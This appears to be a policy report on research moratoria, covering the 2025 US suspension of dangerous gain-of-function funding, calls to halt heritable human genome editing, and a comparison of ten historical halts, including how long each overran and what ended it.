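OSTP describes the policy as a shift from lists of agents to a risk-based approach. That is accurate when the policy is compared with the older dual-use policies, but P3CO had already defined its scope by what an experiment was likely to produce. The larger change is that one harmful outcome now brings a project within the definition if the consequences could be serious enough, whereas P3CO required both high transmissibility and high virulence.

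Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern. If a laboratory proposes to build a dangerous agent designed on a computer, the policy applies to that work.

### Who decides under the new policy

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must first state in writing whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous. An official at the university or institute certifies the application. If the work might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the investigator weigh the risks and benefits and write the plan for reducing the risks. The funding agency checks these statements and looks for misclassified projects.

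The agency then sends any potentially dangerous project it is considering to a new independent review body, planned to serve the whole government. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work raises no concern. These audits most clearly address the old complaint about referrals, that under P3CO a project NIH overlooked had little chance of reaching HHS.

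The review body is less independent than its name suggests. Federal funding agencies establish it, and its members will include government officials as well as outside experts, although none may have a conflict of interest. Its recommendations are not binding, and the funding agency decides whether to fund each project.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. OSTP also wants every award to state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording would make it easier to sue an institution under the False Claims Act for falsely certifying compliance.

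OSTP acknowledges that only Congress can stop everyone in the United States from doing dangerous research. But institutions that receive federal life sciences money must now report to the government each year on dangerous or potentially dangerous research they do with non-federal money. The reports will give officials some of the information they lacked during the 2014 pause. Companies and institutes with no federal funding do not have to report.

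### Critics on both sides

Some scientists think the prohibition goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad categories of research, "if shut down, will impede our ability" to deal with outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. Training might reduce the human errors that worry Lipsitch, though safer facilities would do less to prevent them.

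Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports a similar fear among infectious disease and biosafety experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared. The seriousness of this loss would depend on how reviewers interpret the definition. OSTP exempts the development of essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons, but basic research often comes years before any product, so a scientist may struggle to show that an experiment with a dangerous virus qualifies.

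Critics who wanted tougher control, such as Redfield and Moffit five months before the policy came out, got the prohibition but not the independent authority. The policy leaves the final decision with the agencies. The Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, would create a separate board in the executive branch to review federal funding for such research. Another Senate bill, described by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, would deny federal research grants to universities and institutes that do gain-of-function work on certain pathogens. Either proposal would go beyond OSTP's policy, and a law would be harder for a later president to undo.

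The government defends the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complicated and subjective ones. ASPR's page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. One standard is simpler than the overlapping rules of 2025, but it is still partly subjective, because scientists have to judge whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of a harmful outcome and whether experts would give a harmful result a "non-trivial" likelihood.

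### Whether the suspension has ended

After the policy's release, OSTP kept the suspension in force until agencies had issued their own guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, confirmed that everything NIH had flagged would stay paused until then and would afterward be processed under the new rules. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), an August summary for members of a federation of biological research societies, gave the same account. In early September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the projects as paused.

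For research that meets the new definition, the suspension has become a ban on federal funding. The ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, although OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years. Projects that NIH suspended but that turn out not to meet the definition may regain their funding after review. Until the review body starts work, many scientists with suspended projects cannot know whether their work meets the definition.

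OSTP gives two deadlines for the agency guidance. The policy's introduction allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027 if the count starts from the policy's approval. The implementation section allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and NIH has adopted this shorter limit. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October.

No public sign of the guidance or the review body had appeared by early December 2026. On 17 November the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy for life sciences clients without mentioning guidance from any agency. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because a short newsletter item could easily leave out a recent notice. If no agency had met the conditions by early December, the suspension had lasted nineteen months.

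In August NIH published a draft of a different policy, which would replace its recombinant DNA Guidelines, first issued in 1976, with rules for all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. Finishing that policy would not restart the suspended projects, because their return depends on the guidance and review body that OSTP required in July.

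## A moratorium called for but never agreed: heritable human genome editing

The US government could stop some pathogen research because it funded that research. No government or funder has comparable control over heritable genome editing worldwide, so people who want a halt have had to call for one. They did so in 2015, 2019 and 2025, on different terms each time, but governments never agreed to a global moratorium. National laws, funding rules and professional disapproval restrain the practice instead.

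### The calls of 2015

CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen point, made heritable human genome editing an urgent question. By early 2015 researchers had used it to change inherited DNA in mice and monkeys, and there were rumours that someone had tried it on human embryos.

On 12 March, Edward Lanphier, who chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors asked scientists in *Nature* not to modify human embryos, even for research. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported their fear that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development", by which they meant somatic editing. According to Akst's *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium*, Lanphier was speaking for the whole alliance. Its members included companies with an interest in the public distinguishing somatic editing from embryo editing.

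A week later Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015), in *A Prudent Path Forward*, asked for less. Baltimore and Berg had helped to organise Asilomar, and the group concluded from it that public trust depends on open discussion. They wanted to "strongly discourage" any clinical use, even in countries that might permit it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. They also wanted more laboratory research, since nobody could judge the risks without measuring how often CRISPR changed the wrong piece of DNA. They did not say how long the restraint should last or use the word "moratorium".

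They also proposed an international meeting, which the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held in Washington that December. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory work on embryos could continue as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

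In effect this was a moratorium with two exit conditions and no end date. Scientists can test the first condition, but the organisers did not explain how to test the second or whose consensus counted. They wanted people to revisit the question regularly. In 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded that heritable editing might one day be allowable for certain serious diseases. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, that committee called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition.

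### He Jiankui

In November 2018, at the second international summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A third edited child followed. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, and Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reports that he doctored laboratory results so that HIV-positive men could father them. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is still no proof that the edit protects them. He Jiankui has said the children are healthy, but nobody has verified this.

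The case matters because existing restraints did not stop someone who kept his plans from the authorities. The summit organisers had declared clinical use irresponsible three years earlier, most scientists agreed with them, and Gizmodo describes the experiment as a deliberate breach of ethical guidelines and the law. Some Western scientists had known about the project and even collaborated on it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, but they did not stop it either.

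The 1974 halt relied on the fact that a scientist who broke it would have to publish the evidence. He Jiankui also revealed his own breach, but only after the girls whose genomes he had edited were born. The prospect of exposure can deter people who fear their colleagues' judgment, but exposure cannot undo a heritable genetic change.

In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for "illegal medical practice", according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. The Chinese government also changed the law. After his release in 2022, he returned to gene-editing research without government support.

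He Jiankui's prison sentence may have discouraged imitators. A Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, had announced plans of his own, but in May 2025 the Stanford law professor Henry Greely told a meeting of regulators that no publicly known work had come close to human use. Foong records in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that Greely did not rule out secret work.

### Five years, then conditions

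The scandal led to the most carefully designed of the proposals, which Lander, Baylis and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2019. The 18 signatories came from seven countries and included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR editing. They wanted every government to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, and suggested that five years "might be appropriate", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).

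After that, each country could decide for itself to permit a particular use, provided that it met three conditions, which BioEdge summarises as

- a robust international debate,
- a well-informed judgement that the use was justifiable, and
- a social consensus in favour.

The halt would not have applied to somatic treatment or to laboratory work not meant to lead to a birth. The signatories also proposed a coordinating body, either independent or part of the World Health Organization (WHO). Compliance would have been voluntary, and countries would have kept control of their own science, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

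Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* describes a plan to use the five years for public education and debate while scientists refined the editing tools. NIH backed the call, and its director, Francis Collins, supported it strongly.

If governments had adopted the proposal at once, the fixed period would have ended in March 2024. By then the WHO had published advice on governance, but countries had not set up a binding framework. The most active debate about permitting the practice was about to begin in a country that had barely consulted its own scientists.

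### Moratorium or pathway

Several scientists opposed clinical use in 2019 but refused to support a moratorium. They disliked the word partly for its tone, as Baltimore's remark about firm rules suggests, but they also had practical objections.

Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR editing with Charpentier and had joined the 2015 call in *Science*, preferred strict regulation that would rule out clinical use until the scientific, ethical and social issues were settled. She told STAT that a moratorium would be indefinite and "provides no pathway toward possible responsible use". She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the world needed international requirements, with consequences for anyone who broke them. Baltimore, George Daley of Harvard Medical School and George Church objected that a moratorium could not be enforced and that it was unclear how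 long it should last or who could end it.

Two of these objections fit the 2019 proposal badly, because it suggested a length and left the decision at the end to national governments. Doudna's complaint applies better to the second stage. Nobody has defined "social consensus", so a government that wanted to wait forever could always say it had not been reached. Horton's point about solar geoengineering, that a halt with conditions too vague to meet is a ban in practice, applies here. But Doudna's own alternative has the same weakness, because regulation that lasts until people resolve the ethical issues has no end date either.

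The academies chose the pathway and set up an international commission in 2019. Its 2020 report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, recommended that nobody try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a genetically related child without the disease. It also called for each country to hold a wide public discussion before deciding whether to allow the practice at all.

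This approach has the advantage that a laboratory can measure its work against the safety criteria. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the commission worked out how to proceed before anyone had agreed to proceed. A company that meets the technical standard will say that it has earned permission. But speakers at South Africa's national dialogue in October 2026 stressed that technical safety would leave questions about unequal access, eugenics and the treatment of disabled people unanswered. Lander and his co-authors insisted that they did not want to rule out any outcome.

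In practice, the two sides disagree about what should happen once someone demonstrates safe editing. Under the pathway, a regulator could consider a first trial as soon as the country had agreed to allow one, whereas under a fixed period everyone would have to wait until it ended. As long as no method is safe enough, both approaches forbid the same thing, so the argument could go on for years without affecting anyone's conduct.

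Enforcement is a problem for both a moratorium and a published list of criteria. One critic quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. That is probably right, but He did not work alone. A plain rule agreed by governments might have given the colleagues who knew about the experiment a clearer reason to report it, and someone to report it to. A published list of criteria could do the same only if people treated it as a rule.

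### What the law forbids

Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries have laws against heritable human genome editing. This is probably not a new count, since a 2020 survey by Baylis and three colleagues also found 70 countries with outright prohibitions, plus five whose prohibitions allowed exceptions. Wits University reported in November 2026 that no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing.

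The Oviedo Convention of 1997, which binds much of Europe, forbids interventions intended to change the genome of descendants. Britain's fertility regulator licenses researchers to edit embryos, but they must destroy the embryos within 14 days and may not transfer them to a woman.

American law is less direct. No federal statute explicitly makes heritable editing a crime, but a clinical trial needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Congress has forbidden the agency to consider any application that involves heritable changes to an embryo. The ban is part of the yearly spending law, so it would lapse if Congress left it out once. Federal funding rules also bar public money for the research, but they don't apply to private laboratories.

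### South Africa's guidelines

South Africa has come closer than any other country to opening a route to heritable editing. In May 2024, its National Health Research Ethics Council issued new research guidelines with a section on the practice. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which defends the guidelines, describes a regulated path that could eventually have led to clinical trials. Researchers would have needed a compelling scientific justification, a government minister's authorisation and a plan for long-term monitoring.

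The section went almost unnoticed until October, when Baylis and Hasson (2024) wrote in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that South Africa appeared to be the first country to explicitly permit the creation of genetically modified children. The council denied this. Its chair, Penelope Engel-Hills, acknowledged that the wording might have caused "unnecessary alarm" but said that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act legalised heritable editing as a therapy (Daily Maverick, 2024).

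The legal dispute is over section 57 of that Act, which forbids people to manipulate genetic material, including that of embryos, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". The council treated the section as a clear prohibition on heritable editing. Thaldar and his co-authors argue that the closing phrase limits the whole section to cloning. They point out that without this limit, the ban on manipulating genetic material would also outlaw ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Their reading seems more natural, and if a court agreed, South Africa would have no statute against heritable editing. Researchers would still need ethics approval for a trial.

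In July 2025, after fourteen months, the council withdrew the section and replaced it with a note that the country needed further consultation. Thaldar and colleagues blame the withdrawal partly on misleading criticism, but concede that the council had consulted only research ethics committees, leaving out geneticists and the public. The national dialogue of October 2026 was meant to begin the wider discussion and reached no decision. South Africa has therefore replaced a pathway with an open-ended wait, and nobody has said what would end it.

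### What researchers have learned

Most of those who called for a moratorium did not include laboratory research, which has produced information about safety. The original form of CRISPR, which He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of the DNA. Several studies found that in human embryos these cuts can cause large unintended changes and perhaps the loss of a whole chromosome.

*Base editing*, a newer form, changes a single letter of DNA without that double cut. In June 2026 Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge published a study in *Nature* that used it in donated embryos to find out what the gene NANOG does in early development. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia University used it in newly fertilised eggs to change two well-studied genes, one that regulates cholesterol and one that encodes a form of haemoglobin. Both teams found a lower risk of chromosome damage. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist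 at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took no part in either study, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was a "non-starter".

Two problems remained in both studies. Some embryos showed *mosaicism*, meaning the edit had not taken effect in every cell, and there were *off-target* changes to genes the researchers had not meant to edit. Mosaicism is harder to manage in a clinic. Doctors can test a few cells from an embryo, but they cannot tell from those whether all the others carry the edit, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. If the unedited cells formed the liver, an edit intended to prevent liver disease might fail.

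These findings did not result from a halt. Niakan was studying how embryos develop, and Egli's work did not depend on a suspension of clinical use. If scientists had done what Lanphier and his co-authors asked in 2015, they would know much less about what either technique does to a human embryo.

Researchers have also explained that few people need the technique, because couples who risk passing on a single-gene disease can usually have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of being free of the disease, and only in exceptionally rare cases would all of a couple's embryos be affected. Some couples still struggle to have a child this way. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Nicole Ezra, who inherited a condition that causes bowel cancer, describes repeated rounds of IVF that yielded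 one healthy embryo and then a miscarriage. She and her husband have invested in a company that hopes to repair embryos like the ones they could not use.

Governance has moved more slowly than the science. In March 2019 a WHO committee proposed a public registry of studies that edit human embryos and suggested that journals refuse to publish work missing from it, as The Transmitter reported. In 2021 the WHO issued a broader framework that included registries, a confidential way to report malpractice and a review after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no review had appeared by the end of 2025. In October 2026 two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, were still asking in *JAMA* for common standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before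 heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

### The ten-year call and the companies

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine joined the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy in asking for a ten-year global moratorium. The three organisations wanted stronger treaties and national laws. They also wanted to withhold funding and patents from people who pursued heritable editing, and to restrict their access to equipment and materials. These measures would constrain a private company more than a plea to colleagues would. But the statement has no legal force, as BioNews noted, and can only guide national legislatures.

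The organisations' motives had changed little in ten years. Like Lanphier in 2015, they warned that premature use could damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole. Their members have money and reputations at stake in somatic treatments, though that does not make the warning wrong.

During 2025 reporters identified three start-ups that hoped to edit embryos and perhaps use them in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a sudden commercial interest in a field that had been largely academic. Part of the attraction is the potentially low cost. Somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, whereas Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, once estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand.

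Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays British and American press reports. The article also repeats reports that the company was considering doing its early research in the United Arab Emirates. Harrington says Preventive has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

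Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York, which tests its gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie told NPR she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the bar on the FDA. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release and says he has no part in the company.

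Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thinks Origin is giving people false hope and could set the field back with a mistake. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, believes such companies are really interested in improving babies, which Tie denies. Alta Charo, a law professor who signed the 2015 commentary in *Science*, fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. Charo's worry bears most directly on the case for a global agreement, because a patient and open firm in New York may face a hasty and secretive competitor abroad.

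The three organisations responded to the news in November 2025. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they rejected the claim that the technology was ready and asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny recognition to anyone who worked outside the existing rules. They also changed the conditions for ending the halt.

| Call | What it would stop | How long |
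|---|---|---|
| Lanphier and co-authors, March 2015 | All editing of human embryos, even for research | Long enough to work out safety and ethical issues |
| Baltimore and colleagues, March 2015 | Clinical use | While scientists and governments discuss the implications |
| Summit organisers, December 2015 | Clinical use | Until safety is resolved and society broadly agrees |
| Lander and colleagues, March 2019 | Clinical use | About five years, then until a country meets three conditions |
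| Three organisations, May 2025 | Clinical use | Ten years |
| The same three, November 2025 | Clinical use | Until there is robust governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety over several generations |

### What ten years would be for, and who would decide

The three organisations gave two reasons for wanting time. The first was technical. Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said that scientists lack the tools to make heritable editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, independently gave the same estimate.

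If they are right, patients would lose very little under the moratorium, because no safe treatment would be ready before it expired. It would hardly affect careful researchers either, since they would be waiting for the technique to be safe anyway. It would matter mainly for people willing to go ahead before then, and they are the least likely to respect a voluntary halt. The proposed limits on money, patents and equipment therefore matter more than the moratorium's ten-year length.

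The November statement makes the technical purpose harder to achieve within ten years. The organisations now want safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates before anyone moves to humans. Macaques, the monkeys most often used in laboratories, first breed at about four years old, so the grandchildren of the first edited animals would be born roughly nine years after the experiment began. Researchers would then need more time to see whether those animals stayed healthy. Such a study could finish by May 2035 only if it started almost at once, and the organisations warned that even good results might not carry over to people.

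The second reason was to allow time for deliberation. Miguel Forte, ISCT's president, said neither the field nor the wider world had had time to consider the implications. Kerry Bowman, a bioethicist at the University of Toronto, supports the aim but asked in Gizmodo, "to what end?" He expects that without research, planning and public discussion the subject will be set aside for ten years. The record since 2015 supports his view to some extent. Scientists have made steady progress on safety without any moratorium, while the WHO's promised review had not appeared more than a year after it was due. The three organisations asked for a continuing global dialogue but did not say in their announcements who would run it.

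Greely gave regulators another argument for a strict rule: a ban now leaves room for flexibility later. That flexibility depends on someone being willing and able to reopen the question. Federally funded IVF research stayed blocked after 1980 because the ethics board that had to approve it no longer existed.

The organisations also did not say in those announcements who would decide what to do when the ten years were up. In 2019 Lander and colleagues had proposed that national governments decide, with an international body to coordinate them. Without an agreement, the same governments would decide by default, each under its own law. The Oviedo Convention would still bind its members after May 2035, the FDA would stay barred for as long as Congress renewed the clause, and a company in a country with no rule would be as free to proceed as it is today.

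## Stated length, actual length and what ends a halt

Governments never agreed to the ten-year halt on heritable editing, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted ten years. Ten halts that did begin offer some guide. The table adds two American cases to those already described: a halt on federal funding for fetal tissue transplants and California's five-year ban on human cloning.

| Halt | Start | Stated length | Actual length | Exit condition | What ended it |
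|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, worldwide | July 1974 | None, but a meeting planned for early 1975 | 7 months; at least 23 for work needing weakened bacteria | Better evaluation of the hazards, or a way to prevent spread | Replacement rules |
| Research on living fetuses, US funding | 1974 | Four months for a commission's report | About a year | The commission's recommendations | Condition met and replacement rules |
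| Recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts | July 1976 | 3 months | At least 6 months | A review board's report | Replacement rules |
| Riskier fetal research, US funding | 1985 | Until a committee gave advice | About 8 years | The committee's advice | Political change |
| Fetal tissue transplants, US funding | March 1988 | None | 4 years 10 months | An advisory panel's report | Political change |
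| Human cloning, California | January 1998 | 5 years | 5 years, then a permanent ban | None beyond the date | A ban, adopted before the date |
| New genetically modified crops, EU | 1999 | None | About 5 years | Stricter rules | Condition met and replacement rules |
| Bird flu transmission studies, worldwide | 20 January 2012 | 60 days | 369 days | At first only the date, later clear safety conditions | Researchers judged the condition met |
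| Gain-of-function research, US funding | 17 October 2014 | Under a year, as a target | 1,159 days at HHS | A new policy | Condition met and replacement rules |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, US funding | 5 May 2025 | 120 days for a new policy | 449 days to the policy; about 19 months and apparently continuing in early December 2026 | A new policy, later also guidance and a review body | Part has become a ban |

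### How far the halts overran

Dividing the actual length by the stated length gives an overrun ratio. The influenza researchers' 60-day pause lasted 369 days, a ratio of 6.2. The 2014 funding pause, which officials hoped to finish in under a year, ran for at least 3.2 times as long as planned. Cambridge's three-month moratorium lasted at least twice as long as planned. OSTP had 120 days to produce its policy, and the White House released it after 449, a ratio of 3.7. If the suspension was still in force in early December 2026, it had lasted about 4.8 times as long as the policy was supposed to take.

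A high ratio of actual to stated length can simply mean that the stated length was too short. The influenza halt has the highest ratio in the table but ran over by only 309 days, while the 2014 pause ran over by almost 800. The overrun in days would matter more than the ratio to a researcher trying to keep a laboratory staffed.

The 2025 figure also depends on what counts as a stated length. The 120 days in the White House's executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), applied only to writing the policy. Elliott (2025), a legal commentary, reports that NIH announced a new policy would be in place within 120 days. Scientists therefore had good reason to plan for a halt of about four months, although nobody had promised that the work could restart then.

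The condition for lifting the suspension became harder to meet over time. Under the order, the condition was completing the policy. In June 2025 NIH changed this to "implementation of the new policy", in wording that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. By July 2026 OSTP was also asking for agency guidance and a working review body. Under the order's wording, the government could have lifted the suspension when it approved the policy, 441 days after the suspension began.

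The condition for ending the pause is still ambiguous. In its July 2026 notice, NIH wrote both that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements and that the suspension would lift once "departments and agencies" had issued guidance. If only NIH's guidance counts, NIH can release its projects by itself once the review body exists, but if every agency's guidance counts, one slow department could hold up all the others. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date, but that was only the deadline for the guidance.

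### Four endings

A halt can end because its date passes, its exit condition is met, new rules replace it, or political control changes.

None of the ten halts ended solely because its end date arrived. Cambridge's council extended its halt when the date came, and the influenza researchers agreed to extend theirs before its date. California's halt ended on schedule, but the legislature had already passed a permanent law to replace it.

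Replacement rules helped end five of the halts. In three cases (the fetal research halt of 1974, the European halt and the 2014 pause), the halt was meant to last until the rules, or the advice behind them, were ready, so meeting the condition and adopting the rules were nearly the same event. The recombinant DNA halt of 1974 differed because scientists resumed work under new rules before anyone had properly evaluated the hazards. The Cambridge council also adopted rules, on the advice of its review board.

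Only the influenza halt ended on a claim that its condition had been met while some of the rules were still missing. The researchers themselves made that claim, a month before HHS issued its criteria.

The two halts that ended with a political change both concerned fetal research, and both lasted longer than the procedure that was supposed to end them. The committee whose advice Congress wanted in 1985 lost its funding before it reported. The halt on transplants is more instructive because it continued even after its advisers reported.

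### The fetal tissue halt, 1988–1993

In the 1980s researchers hoped to treat Parkinson's disease by transplanting brain tissue from aborted fetuses. In March 1988 the official in charge of health policy at HHS suspended federal funding for transplants of tissue from induced abortions and asked NIH to convene a panel on the ethical and scientific questions. The panel reported in December. A large majority thought it was acceptable for the government to fund the research, as long as doctors kept a woman's decision to have an abortion separate from any decision to donate tissue.

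The exit condition was met within nine months, but in November 1989 HHS Secretary Louis Sullivan extended the halt indefinitely, arguing that the research might encourage abortion. In 1992 Congress passed a bill to restore funding, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it. President Clinton lifted the halt on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office, and later that year Congress wrote safeguards much like the panel's into law.

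The halt continued for about four years after the advisers finished. Their report could not settle the matter because the officials who received it objected to the source of the tissue, and evidence about safety was irrelevant to that objection. In Herzog and Parson's terms, the government had set up a risk-management procedure for a conflict of principle.

### Why halts overrun

People usually begin the work needed to end a halt only after the halt has started. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, complains that nobody analysed the risks and benefits of the bird flu experiments before the controversy broke out. He is a virologist and a partisan, writing for Biosafety Now, a group that wants tighter control of such research. The dates support him on this point, since the government commissioned Gryphon's study only after the 2014 pause had begun.

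Consultation also tends to take longer than the people who announce a halt expect. Wain-Hobson quotes a November 2012 article in which Fauci conceded that answering public concerns could "delay or even immobilize" important experiments. By then the 60-day pause had lasted more than nine months. Wain-Hobson reads the remark as an attempt to cast critics as enemies of public health, but it accurately predicted what happened after 2014.

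Nobody is obliged to finish the work, either. The 2025 order includes a standard clause saying that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a scientist whose grant NIH had suspended could not sue over OSTP's missed deadline. OSTP lost nothing by missing it, while the grant money stayed frozen.

The order contained two other deadlines, and they make a useful comparison:

- OSTP had 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which are meant to keep dangerous sequences away from people who would misuse them. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, NIH notified its grantees about the new screening policy on 13 November 2026. That was 557 days after the order, though OSTP may have finished the policy somewhat earlier.
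- OSTP had 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money, and any proposal for legislation was due at the same time. In July 2026, after 441 days, OSTP was still writing that an interagency working group "will" explore such measures.

Neither task involved a halt. The old screening rules stayed in force until the new ones were ready, so suppliers and laboratories carried on. If halts made officials work faster, the policy scientists were waiting for should have arrived much closer to its deadline than the other two. It came sooner than the screening notice but was still nearly eleven months late. One executive order is weak evidence, but it suggests the delay came from the way the government makes policy and that stopping the research did little to shorten it.

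Seger (2026), in *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest*, mentions the long lapse in federal funding in October and November 2025, which disrupted NIH's work. The lapse may also have lengthened the delay, but it began after OSTP had already missed its 2 September deadline.

The steps also follow one another, so a delay in one postpones the rest. Under the July 2026 policy, the Executive Office of the President must clear every agency's implementation plan. Each university must then set up its own review committee and procedures by 16 January 2027, and it cannot send a potentially dangerous project to a funder until it has done so. If a university took until that date and the government's reviewers took their full 90 days, a project suspended in 2025 could return in mid-April 2027 at the earliest, nearly two years after the order, even if everyone met the remaining deadlines.

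Exemptions can reduce the pressure to end a halt, as they probably did after 2014, when NIH exempted the most urgent projects. The 2025 order let agency heads make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP, but NIH refused to consider any. Every affected scientist therefore had a reason to press for a decision, yet the policy was still late. Researchers who depend on federal grants may not be able to press the government very hard.

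### The halt that kept to its date

California banned human cloning for five years from 1 January 1998, after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The law provided for a panel of advisers to study the subject, and the panel reported in January 2002, almost a year before the ban was due to expire. It recommended permanently banning cloning to produce a child, and regulating cloning for medical research rather than prohibiting it. In September 2002 the legislature made the ban on cloning to produce a child permanent, and research cloning stayed legal.

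If California's legislators had done nothing, cloning a child would have become legal there on 1 January 2003. Almost nobody in politics wanted that, so the legislators had a strong reason to decide on time. In Washington in 2014 and 2025, doing nothing kept each halt in place, and the people who wanted a decision were mostly researchers who had no power to make one.

This comparison favours a halt that lapses on a fixed date, but California's case was easy because few scientists wanted to clone a child and five years was long enough even for a slow committee. If a halt lapses before the protective work is finished, laboratories return to the same danger they left. The influenza researchers would have been in that position in March 2012 had they kept to their 60 days, since no country had its protections ready.

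### Whether a brief halt becomes permanent

Some opponents of moratoria worry less about losing a few years than about never being allowed to resume. Fauci reported that fear among influenza researchers in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on when to deploy systems far more capable than people. He lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever making it permanent.

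Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could be extended endlessly. People weigh immediate downsides much more heavily than distant ones, so they may postpone the launch each time its date arrives. Or each group of decision-makers may prefer to wait a few decades, by which time another group with the same preference has replaced it. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

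Two of the ten halts became bans, wholly or in part. California's ban covers only cloning to produce a child, and legislators adopted it openly on their advisers' recommendation, so it is a poor example of a brief pause growing beyond anyone's control.

The 2025 suspension better fits the fear that a pause will lead to a ban. The order told OSTP to strengthen independent oversight and clearly define the scope of the research, but not to prohibit all of it. A scientist reading it in May 2025 might have expected to resume work under stricter review. Instead, in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director welcomed the new policy as the first "explicit prohibition" on such work. Wain-Hobson, who approves of the policy, reads it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) as forbidding the Fouchier and Kawaoka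 experiments and any attempt to recreate the 1918 influenza virus.

The permanent ban is also broader than the temporary suspension, so people who had accepted the suspension ended up under stricter rules. The order covered work that sought or achieved one of seven harmful outcomes, and the policy adds work with a "substantial risk" of achieving one. The order listed making human populations more susceptible to an agent, and OSTP extended this to animals and plants.

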